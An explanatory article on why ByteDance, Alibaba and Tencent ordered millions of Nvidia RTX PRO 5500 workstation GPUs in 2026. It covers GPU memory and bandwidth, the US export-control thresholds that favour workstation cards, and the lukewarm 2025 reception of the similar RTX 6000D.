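# Why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 workstation GPUs for AI

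## The order, and the kinds of chip involved

On 20 October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards from Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI chips. Nvidia had launched the card a month earlier for workstations, the powerful computers used by engineers, designers and film studios. The three companies want it mainly for inference, which means running AI models that they have already trained. At the list price of about $11,400 a card, their orders are worth more than $35 billion. Hardly any of the cards have arrived. Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from early 2027.

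Nearly all public information about the orders comes from people Reuters did not name. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), the Reuters story as published by BNN Bloomberg, attributes the order total to two people familiar with the matter who were not authorized to speak to the media. Those two and a third person said Nvidia could not guarantee that it would fill the orders. All three said the chips were mainly for inference, according to Stan (2026) in The Next Web's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. None of the three buyers has confirmed the orders, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) noted the next day, though an Nvidia spokesperson acknowledged growing demand.

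The articles that followed in October mostly retold the Reuters story, so their number doesn't show how well anyone has checked it. Stan states that The Next Web did not verify the report. The Information, a US technology publication, published further reporting on 2 December. 정 (2026), in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*, relayed its findings for the Korean site inews24. Chinese orders for the card had passed ten million, and ByteDance and other firms had found in early tests that large numbers of linked cards could also train small models. Two newsrooms have now described very large orders, so it is hard to doubt that the orders exist. Any single figure is less certain, and "mainly for inference" is best read as the companies' plan in October.

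All three buyers need AI computing for services with hundreds of millions of users. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, which use AI models to choose the next video each viewer sees. It also runs the Doubao chatbot, the Seedance video generator and a cloud business. Alibaba has an online shopping business and a large cloud business, and it develops the Qwen family of models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and has a very large video-game business. It also runs a cloud business and the Yuanbao chatbot, and develops the Hunyuan models for text, images and video.

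The three companies are also longtime Nvidia customers. ByteDance at one point held about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) worth of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, and sold some of that stock to its two rivals, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Caijing summarized in Chen's *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. An order worth tens of billions of dollars is therefore large but not out of character for these firms, though the choice of product is odd.

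### What a GPU does for AI

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to work out the colors of millions of pixels at once, and AI models need much the same kind of arithmetic. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in large tables. To process text, the computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one table after another. Most of the multiplications within a step do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units finishes them far sooner than an ordinary processor with a few dozen larger ones. The RTX PRO 5500 has 21,760 of these small units, as many as Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, according to *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026). It also has Tensor Cores, which are circuits that specialize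 in multiplying tables of numbers.

Companies use GPUs both to train AI models and to run them, which is called inference. Training sets a model's parameters. The computer runs the model on a large body of data, measures how far its output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the finished model answers users' questions. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* notes that inference generally takes less computing power than training. That is true of a single answer, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produces so many answers that the work can still fill a data center.

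Training also needs far more memory than inference. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes (GB) when each parameter is stored in one byte, a common choice for inference, so one GPU with somewhat more memory than that can hold it. To train the same model, the computer must also store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. A widely used training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB in all, before counting intermediate results. No single GPU of 2026 has that much memory, so developers have to spread the model over many GPUs, which must exchange results at every step.

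### Workstation cards and data-center accelerators

Nvidia sells GPUs for AI in two broad forms. A workstation card is a graphics card that plugs into a standard motherboard in a professional's computer and has sockets for monitors. A data-center accelerator is a chip for AI work in large linked clusters. Large AI companies outside China would more typically install accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and the newer B300, so these are the natural comparison for the RTX PRO 5500.

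The two forms differ most in their memory, whose size and bandwidth both matter. Size limits how large a model one GPU can hold, and bandwidth is the amount of data the GPU can read from memory each second. The figures for the RTX PRO 5500 come from 凤凰网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), a launch report on a Chinese news portal that takes them from Nvidia's website. The figures for the two accelerators come from Nvidia's specifications.

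| Chip | Memory size | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB | 1,398 GB/s |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| B300 | up to 288 GB | about 8,000 GB/s |

The workstation card has three-fifths of the H200's memory but less than a third of its bandwidth, and for a chatbot the bandwidth gap can matter more. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each new token the GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory again. With the 70 GB model above, reading the parameters once takes the RTX PRO 5500 about 0.050 seconds (70 divided by 1,398), so it can write at most 20 tokens a second for one user. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 69 tokens a second on an H200 and 114 on a B300. In practice, operators answer many users in the same pass, which raises the total output of any of these chips, and many recent models use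 only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The ratio between the chips still gives a fair idea of how much slower the RTX PRO 5500 is.

The gap comes from two different kinds of memory. The RTX PRO 5500 uses GDDR7, the latest generation of the memory found on gaming cards. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU, and each exchanges data with it over 32 lines. The accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which comes in stacks of eight or twelve memory chips. Each stack sits right beside the GPU, close enough for 1,024 data lines. A single GDDR7 line is faster than a single HBM line, but not by nearly enough to make up for having so few. GDDR7 is cheaper and easier to get. HBM is expensive, only three companies make it in quantity, and AI chip designers worldwide compete for it.

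HBM also complicates packaging, the stage of manufacture that connects the finished silicon to the rest of the hardware. A GPU and its memory stacks need thousands of lines between them, so a manufacturer has to mount them together on a base with extremely fine wiring. The B300 has two large pieces of GPU silicon and eight HBM stacks in one such package. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia, and has been short of capacity for it for years. The RTX PRO 5500 has one piece of GPU silicon in a conventional package, so Nvidia can build it without using HBM or the advanced packaging lines. It still needs chips from TSMC's factories, where it competes for capacity with Nvidia's other products.

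Workstation cards also differ from Nvidia's accelerators in their interconnect, the links GPUs use to exchange data. The accelerators use NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which joins eight GPUs in a typical server and up to 72 in its largest racks. Workstation cards use PCIe, the standard slot that also connects storage drives and network cards to a computer. Nvidia lists a sixteen-lane PCIe Gen 5 connection for the RTX PRO 6000 series, the larger cards in the 5500's product line. This connection carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction, compared with 450 for NVLink on an H200 and 900 on a B300. Moving 70 GB from one GPU to another would take over a second by PCIe and less than a sixth of a second between two H200s.

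How much a slow link between cards matters depends on the job. If a model fits on one card, that card can answer questions while exchanging almost no data with the others, so a slow link has little effect. The effect is greater when a model spans several cards. It is greatest when training a large model, because the cards exchange corrections at every step and their expensive processors sit idle while they wait. Early tests reported by The Information found that linked cards can train small models, which is interesting but limited evidence because small models put the least strain on the links. 정 adds that linking many weaker cards increases electricity use and running costs.

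Nvidia designed the RTX PRO 5500 for rack-mounted workstations, 凤凰网 reports, and gave it up to four monitor sockets and video-encoding hardware, which a server answering chatbot questions has little use for. But Nvidia does sell another card in the same family, the RTX PRO 6000, for both workstations and servers. It comes in a Workstation Edition for computers with a single GPU, a lower-power version for machines with up to four, and a Server Edition without its own fans, which Nvidia recommends for data-center work, including inference. It is therefore normal to use a card from this family in a server, though ordering such cards by the million in place of accelerators is unusual.

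### The puzzle

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run some of the largest data centers in China and have the engineers and money to use the best accelerators. The card they ordered compares poorly with those accelerators on every measure in the table. Why would they want millions of a product made for desks and small racks?

US export controls are part of the reason. They bar sales of the B300 to China and require a license for the H200, which officials grant or refuse case by case. The RTX PRO 5500 complies with the rules, and BNN Bloomberg ranks it among the most powerful Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers. Limited supply may be another reason, since companies allowed to buy a better chip may find few for sale, and China's own chipmakers cannot yet produce enough to fill the gap. The card may also be good enough for inference despite its weakness in training, or provide a useful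 amount of memory and computing power for $11,400, even after the cost of the extra electricity.

A last possible explanation is that the three companies expected Nvidia to ration the cards, and so may have ordered more than they needed in the hope of a larger share. Nvidia has warned that it can fill only a small part of the orders, perhaps as little as one percent according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. If so, the figure of three million cards partly reflects competition for supply as well as demand for computing. This would help explain the number of cards, but not why the companies chose this model.

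## 2022 to 2025: how US rules came to treat workstation cards differently

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls which Nvidia chips can be exported to China. In October 2022, BIS added an entry for AI chips, 3A090, to its list of products that companies need a license to export. The entry sets limits on a chip's performance. A companion entry covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips, so a graphics card's status depends on its chip. Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its products for China to fit under the limits, and BIS has changed the limits partly in response. The lenient treatment of workstation cards resulted from this back-and-forth in 2023.

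### October 2022: computing power and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's military as the main reason for the new entry. The bureau said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens.

A chip needed a license for export to China if it met both of two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, had to be 4,800 or more. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, counting both directions but excluding traffic with its own memory.

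The multiplication puts different number formats on one scale. An AI chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long, so speed times length stays about the same. BIS gave the example of a chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,800 either way.

Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, and the chip's links carry exactly 600 GB per second. BIS had evidently drawn the line just below it. The newer H100 was far over the limit on computing power and had links of 900 GB per second. BIS reviewed most license applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them, so Nvidia could sell AI chips to China in volume only if they stayed under the line.

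A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so slowing its links was enough to exempt it, however fast it calculated. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same computing power but links cut to 400 GB per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same cut to the H100's links. The 2022 rule also covered chips "programmable to have" faster links, so a limit that customers could undo in software would not have been enough. Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

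BIS had a sound reason to limit the links between chips, since slow links hamper the training of large models more than other work. But 400 GB per second was still fast, and engineers could write software that ran calculations while exchanging data. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The slower links made almost no difference to inference on a single chip.

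### October 2023: total performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the entry a year later and dropped the link test. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the 2022 limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new version took effect on 17 November 2023 and uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

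TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that the chip could theoretically do. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in multiplying tables of numbers. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations when they advertise a chip's speed. TPP is therefore the advertised speed times the bit length, much as in 2022.

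Companies had complained that they could calculate the 2022 score in several ways, so BIS specified how to calculate it. The bit length is that of the longer number going into the multiplication. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest score counts. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores. Only "dense" speed counts, meaning the speed when the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because it assumes that half the numbers in a table are zeros the chip can skip.

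Performance density = TPP ÷ silicon area in square millimeters

The area includes all the processor silicon made with non-planar transistors, the kind in every advanced AI chip. Parts of the chip that the manufacturer has switched off still count.

BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several smaller ones. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a company could buy four chips with a TPP of 4,000 and have as much computing power, on paper, as one chip with 16,000. The best chips for this would be small ones with a lot of computing power for their size, which means they have a high density.

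The thresholds and their consequences for sales to China look like this:

| Performance of the chip | Designed or marketed for data centers | Neither designed nor marketed for data centers |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License required | Exporter notifies BIS in advance |
| TPP of 1,600 to under 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License required | Not covered by 3A090 |
| TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800, density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS in advance | Not covered by 3A090 |
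| TPP of 1,600 to under 2,400, density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS in advance | Not covered by 3A090 |
| Anything lower | Not covered by 3A090 | Not covered by 3A090 |

For data-center chips, the density limits get stricter as TPP rises. To sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 without even notifying BIS, a manufacturer must keep its density below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon (4,800 divided by 1.6). Chip factories cannot make a single piece much larger than 850 square millimeters, so the chip would need four pieces. At just under 2,400 TPP, the density must stay below 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimeters and fits on one very large piece. A freely exportable data-center chip therefore has either low performance or a lot of extra silicon, which is expensive.

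### The exception for other chips

The right-hand column of the table comes mostly from a provision called Note 2, which excludes a chip from the entry if the chip is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. The density, link speed and memory speed of such a chip don't matter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to avoid controlling a growing number of ordinary products as technology improved. Each new manufacturing process packs more computing power into the same area, so the performance density of gaming chips rises with every generation, and many had already passed 5.92 in 2023. Without Note 2, Nvidia would have needed licenses to sell mid-range gaming cards in China. BIS also asked for suggestions on how to exempt more chips that raised no concern about training large AI systems, so it evidently did not regard the line as final.

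A chip counts as a data-center product if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. A card that Nvidia designed for workstations but advertised for servers would therefore be one. Note 2 does not mention how the customer uses the card, so a Chinese internet company that installs gaming or workstation cards in a data center does not turn them into data-center products under 3A090. Other restrictions still apply to the sale, including those on military users, supercomputers in China and companies that BIS has blacklisted.

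The entry still covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more even if it isn't for data centers, but its exporter can use License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). A trade-law summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, describes the exception as a notification requirement for a "small number of high-end gaming chips". Exporters can also use it for the weaker data-center chips in the third and fourth rows of the table.

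The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. The notification must include the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, along with a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it. BIS and other agencies review the notification and, by the 25th day, either confirm that the exporter can ship or tell it to apply for a license. One notification can cover many shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to the quantity and value stated in it, but the exporter needs a purchase order for each shipment. The same steps apply to sales to a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries.

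The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the requirement for technical figures and marketing documents in April 2024, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024). Under the same rule, if BIS asks for a license for a chip eligible for the notification route, officials decide case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. BIS called these chips "less sensitive". A gaming or workstation card over the 4,800 line therefore has a realistic chance of approval, which a data-center chip with the same score did not have at the time.

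BIS has since amended the entry but kept the 2023 thresholds and the exemption. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the full entry as of February 2025. By then the entry also covered high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, a change meant to keep that memory from Chinese chipmakers. BIS had also told chip factories and packaging companies, but no one else in the supply chain, to treat an advanced chip as a controlled data-center product unless they have specified evidence to the contrary, such as performance figures from an approved designer.

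In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* changed only the deadline for chip designers to apply for approval, moving it to the end of the year. The notification route was still in the regulations in August, listed in the contents of the bureau's *License Exceptions*.

Two larger changes in 2026 dealt with other questions, so the 4,800 threshold and the exemption below it appear to be still in force in December 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its review of license applications for data-center chips such as the H200. On 16 November it issued a rule on remote access. Haslam (2026), in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, describes the rule as an attempt to stop companies from getting around the hardware controls by using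 chips in data centers abroad. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), a statement from the US House of Representatives, also presents it as a measure against remote use.

### Scores for real chips

Anyone can work out TPP and density from the speeds and silicon areas that Nvidia publishes. All speeds below are for dense 8-bit calculations. Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule, using the same silicon as the H100 with most of its computing power disabled.

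| Chip | Sold for | Operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | Data centers | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L4 | Data centers | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 660.6 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 588.4 | 4,707 | 608.5 | 7.7 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 320.7 | 2,566 | 294.5 | 8.7 |

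The H100 is at more than three times each of the limits that trigger a license requirement. The H20 falls just outside the entry. With 32 more points of TPP, it would have reached 2,400, where a density of 1.6 is enough to require notification. The same computing power on a piece of silicon smaller than 740 square millimeters would have given a density above 3.2, which would also have required notification. The H20 was almost the strongest data-center chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a license or notification under 3A090.

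The RTX 4090 was Nvidia's top gaming card in 2023. Its TPP is over 4,800, so it fell under the entry but could use the notification route. Nvidia listed it among the affected products in a securities filing that October. In December, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, which lowered the TPP to 4,707. The density is still well above 5.92. That doesn't matter for a gaming card, but Nvidia would have needed a license to sell the same chip for data centers, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

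The L4, a small server card, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, use the same silicon design. Nvidia needs a license to send the L4 to China because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. The RTX 4070 Ti is about a third faster and has a higher density, but the entry does not cover it because it was not designed or marketed for data centers.

BIS wrote the density test to stop buyers from replacing one powerful data-center chip with several weaker ones. Eight L4s, for example, have about the same total TPP as one H100. But the test does not apply to gaming and workstation cards, so buyers could still match an H100's TPP with three or four RTX 4090 Ds.

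The RTX 4090 D has only 24 GB of memory, less than a third of the H100's, and no NVLink, so a cluster of them would train a large model very poorly. BIS was chiefly concerned with training when it wrote the 2023 rule, and its explanation of the new thresholds appears under a heading about chips "for AI training". Exempting gaming and workstation cards carries little risk if the concern is training, but more if the buyer wants the cards for inference.

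### April 2025: a limit on bandwidth

The H20 exposed a different weakness in the rules, because neither TPP nor density accounts for memory. Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory, with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second against 3,350 for the H100. A 70 GB model can therefore generate at most about 57 tokens a second for one user on the H20 and 48 on the H100, although the H100 has nearly seven times the computing power. The H20 also kept the H100's full 900 GB per second of links, because BIS had dropped the link test. It was a poor chip for training but a good one for inference, which was taking up a growing share of AI companies' computing.

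On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 15 April. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia said the government was worried that the chips could end up in Chinese supercomputers. The Commerce Department confirmed the requirement and said it also applied to AMD's similar MI308 chip. Nvidia's description contains no exemption for gaming or workstation cards, so a card that passes under Note 2 may still need a license because of its memory bandwidth.

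The government imposed the requirement by writing to the companies, as it had for the A100 and H100 in August 2022. BIS published the 2022 limits within six weeks, in the first version of 3A090, but it published no equivalent in 2025. In February 2025, 3A090 contained no limit on a processor's memory bandwidth, and the April 2026 amendment did not add one.

The figures for these limits come from press reports. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Intel had told Chinese customers its AI chips would need a license if they had memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second or more, link bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a combined total of 1,700 or more. The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory limit, but its link bandwidth is about 1,030 GB per second even with the PCIe connection included, which is below the link limit. In May, Reuters cited an estimate by the investment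 bank Jefferies that put the memory limit higher, at 1,700 to 1,800. The bank may have been describing the limit on the total. By September, Reuters was also reporting a memory limit of 1,400.

Nvidia's products fit the lower number, 1,400 GB per second. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced its top gaming card for China, which had memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second, with a version that has 1,344. The RTX PRO 5500 is closer still, at 1,398. Manufacturers rarely set a specification just under a round number by accident, so 1,400 is probably right, or very nearly so. But outsiders know the figure from a company's message to its customers, and the government could change it by letter without public notice.

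A limit of 1,400 GB per second slows a chatbot to about a third of the H20's top speed for one user. But a workstation card under that limit can have a TPP of up to 4,799, twice the H20's, without needing a license under any of these tests. It can also have as much memory as the manufacturer can fit, because BIS has not limited memory size.

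## 2025: why Chinese firms passed over a similar card

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia offered China the RTX 6000D, a workstation-class card with its performance cut to meet US rules. It was much like the RTX PRO 5500, with the same memory bandwidth, and cost over $4,000 less, but China's large technology companies showed little interest. They were hoping to get stronger chips, especially the H20, which Nvidia was trying to put back on sale.

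### The H20's interrupted sales

In early 2025 the H20 was the best Nvidia chip for AI that Chinese companies could legally buy. They ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, according to a report by The Information cited in *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (Priyanka.G, 2025). Nikkei Asia put the orders of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance alone at $12 billion, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured Nvidia H20 shipments worth billions* (2025), which also gives a figure of one million chips. That is $12,000 a chip, in line with other reports of the price.

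Nvidia delivered only some of these chips before the US government imposed its license requirement on 9 April. It reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April (NVIDIA, 2025). At $10,000 to $12,000 each, that is roughly 400,000 chips across all customers. Nvidia first expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). It eventually took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy.

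The US government reversed course in July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told customers in Beijing that the company was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had promised to grant the licenses, according to an Nvidia post. In mid-August President Trump agreed to the licenses in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

Even then, sales did not restart. In late August Nvidia was still unsure whether it could sell in China, a market that Huang valued at $50 billion (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). By mid-September it had not shipped any H20s under the deal, and the US government had not decided how to collect its share (Reuters, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia caught in 'larger agendas' of US-China clash*). Chinese companies therefore had good reason to expect the H20 back soon, but they did not know when.

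### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese officials also had objections. According to *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025), Beijing demanded an explanation from Nvidia's executives after some US officials suggested that the company could build location tracking into its chips to catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that its chips contained location tracking or any "backdoor" that would let an outsider control them remotely.

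Officials also summoned Nvidia customers, including Tencent and ByteDance, asked them why they were buying the H20 and raised concerns about information security, according to CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters story. But the officials did not forbid the purchases, according to Longport's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying*, which summarizes other Reuters reporting.

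Beijing was probably motivated by its wish for Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, as well as by security. Officials encouraged companies, especially those that worked closely with the government, to stop using Nvidia's products. The alternatives came mainly from the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon. Their chips were in short supply, and technology executives told Reuters that Nvidia's were far better.

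The questioning put informal pressure on the largest buyers but evidently did not deter them. In early September, Alibaba and ByteDance still wanted Nvidia to process their H20 orders, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes*, which also relies on Reuters.

On 15 September, Chinese officials announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated antitrust law by breaking the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli-US maker of networking equipment. Gordon points out that China has used antitrust investigations to show displeasure with US trade policy. US and Chinese delegations were meeting in Madrid for trade talks at the time, so the finding may have had as much to do with those talks as with Mellanox.

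### What Nvidia offered

Huang announced the new card during his July visit to Beijing. He did not name it, but called it a "fully compliant" RTX PRO GPU that was "ideal for digital twin AI for smart factories and logistics". A digital twin is a detailed computer simulation of a real place, such as a warehouse, in which a company can try out changes. Many people correctly guessed that he meant a rumored card known as the 6000D, according to Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. News reports call it both the RTX 6000D and the RTX Pro 6000D.

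Chinese internet companies had little need for factory simulations. CP24 describes the card as designed mainly for inference, and several companies began testing it with Nvidia's server suppliers, which suggests they meant to install it in data centers. Nvidia still had a legal reason to emphasize factories, because advertising the card for data centers could have disqualified it from the US exemption for workstation chips.

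The RTX 6000D was from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, like the B300, but used GDDR memory instead of the faster HBM. Its memory bandwidth was 1,398 GB per second, just under the reported US limit. It cost around 50,000 yuan ($7,000), and Nvidia began shipping it in the week of 15 September.

Bank analysts expected it to sell very well. Morgan Stanley predicted in July that 2 million of the cards were in the pipeline, and JPMorgan forecast in August that Nvidia would have about 1.5 million made in the second half of 2025. At $7,000 each, those would be worth $10.5 billion to $14 billion.

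Actual interest was much lower. Two people with knowledge of purchasing discussions told Reuters that demand was lukewarm and that some major technology companies had decided not to order. Several other companies had told Nvidia they would buy tens of thousands, according to the Financial Times. Even five orders of 90,000 each would have totaled less than a third of JPMorgan's forecast.

### Price and better alternatives

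Reuters' two sources said companies considered the RTX 6000D expensive for what it did. In tests of sample cards, it was slower than the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. The US government bans exports of the RTX 5090 to China, but Chinese buyers could easily get one from unofficial sellers for less than half the price of the RTX 6000D.

Dividing memory bandwidth by price gives a rough measure of a chip's value for inference. The table uses prices from CP24 for the first three chips and from BNN Bloomberg for the RTX PRO 5500.

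| Chip | Price | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth per $1,000 | Availability in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000D | about $7,000 | 1,398 GB/s | 200 GB/s | On sale from September 2025 |
| RTX 5090 | under $3,500 | 1,792 GB/s | over 510 GB/s | Grey market only |
| H20 | $10,000 to $12,000 | 4,000 GB/s | 333 to 400 GB/s | Expected, but not shipping in September 2025 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | about $11,400 | 1,398 GB/s | 123 GB/s | Deliveries due from early 2027 |

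By this measure the RTX 6000D was a poor deal in September 2025. The RTX 5090 gave more than two and a half times as much bandwidth for the money, and the H20 nearly twice as much. But the H20 is weak in raw computing power. The RTX 5090 has only 32 GB of memory, well under half as much as the RTX 6000D, and a 70 GB model needs at least three RTX 5090s. A large company would also find it risky to build a service on tens of thousands of grey-market RTX 5090s with no support from Nvidia, so the H20 was the more realistic alternative.

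The companies were also hoping for the B30A, a Blackwell successor to the H20 that Nvidia was planning for China. Reuters reported that it would have up to six times the H20's performance at twice the price. Wccftech reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to pay as much as $24,000 for one. But Nvidia needed Washington's approval to sell it, and it was unclear whether that would come.

Reuters reported in September 2025 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were waiting for news of the H20 and hoping for the B30A, but it did not then say that this was why companies passed over the RTX 6000D. It made that connection in October 2026, in its story about the RTX PRO 5500 orders. According to Stan's retelling of that story, Chinese firms showed little interest in the earlier card because they hoped Washington would allow more powerful ones. People can easily misremember their motives after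 a year, but the 2025 reporting shows that the firms did have this hope at the time.

Buyers judged the price against the better chips they hoped to get. A company that expected H20s within a few months had little reason to pay $7,000 for a card with about a third of their bandwidth. It would also have had to test the card and design servers around it, then repeat that work when the H20s arrived. The same price might have looked acceptable to a company that expected nothing better for a year or more.

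### The regulator's instruction

On 17 September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX 6000D and cancel their orders. The newspaper cited three people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave the same account later that day, citing its own unnamed sources. The regulator, Alibaba and ByteDance did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. Huang told reporters in London that he was "disappointed with what I see", which suggests he believed the reports.

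Reports differ on which chips the instruction covered. The Financial Times first wrote that it applied to "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word, according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) still described a ban on buying Nvidia's AI chips, with the RTX 6000D as one example. The details in the Bloomberg and Financial Times reports concern only that card, so it is safer to assume the instruction did too. The Financial Times also said the instruction was stronger than the regulators' earlier guidance on the H20.

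None of the reports explains why the regulator singled out the RTX 6000D. China may have had less to lose by refusing it than by refusing the H20. Gordon writes that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's best but might now compare well with what Nvidia could legally sell in China. They would compare better with the RTX 6000D than with the H20, which has much faster memory. Cancelling the orders would also have pushed some spending toward Chinese chipmakers, although they could not yet meet existing demand.

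The instruction came too late to account for all of the weak demand. The regulator contacted companies in the week of 15 September. By then they had tested samples and compared prices, and some had decided not to order. Reuters reported lukewarm demand on 16 September, a day before the Financial Times reported the instruction. Regulators had been questioning companies about the H20 for weeks, so some companies may have held back because they expected trouble. But the same companies still wanted the H20, so fear of the regulator was probably not the main reason.

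Most plausibly, price and the hope of better chips kept planned orders in the tens of thousands, and the regulator then stopped most of them. It is hard to know how the card would have sold otherwise, because Nvidia had only just begun shipping it and some companies might have ordered more once it became clear that the H20 was not coming back quickly.

### What happened to the card

Nvidia later stopped making the RTX 6000D, and the card's price in China had doubled by October 2026, according to Kwon's *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (2026) and InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти замовили чипів Nvidia на понад $35 млрд* (2026). Both articles rely on the Reuters story of 20 October.

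If the price doubled from its 2025 level, the card now costs about 100,000 yuan ($14,000), more than the RTX PRO 5500's list price of $11,400. The price of a discontinued card can rise just because few are left, so this doesn't show that anyone would have bought millions of them. But some buyers will now pay far more than the price others called too expensive a year earlier.

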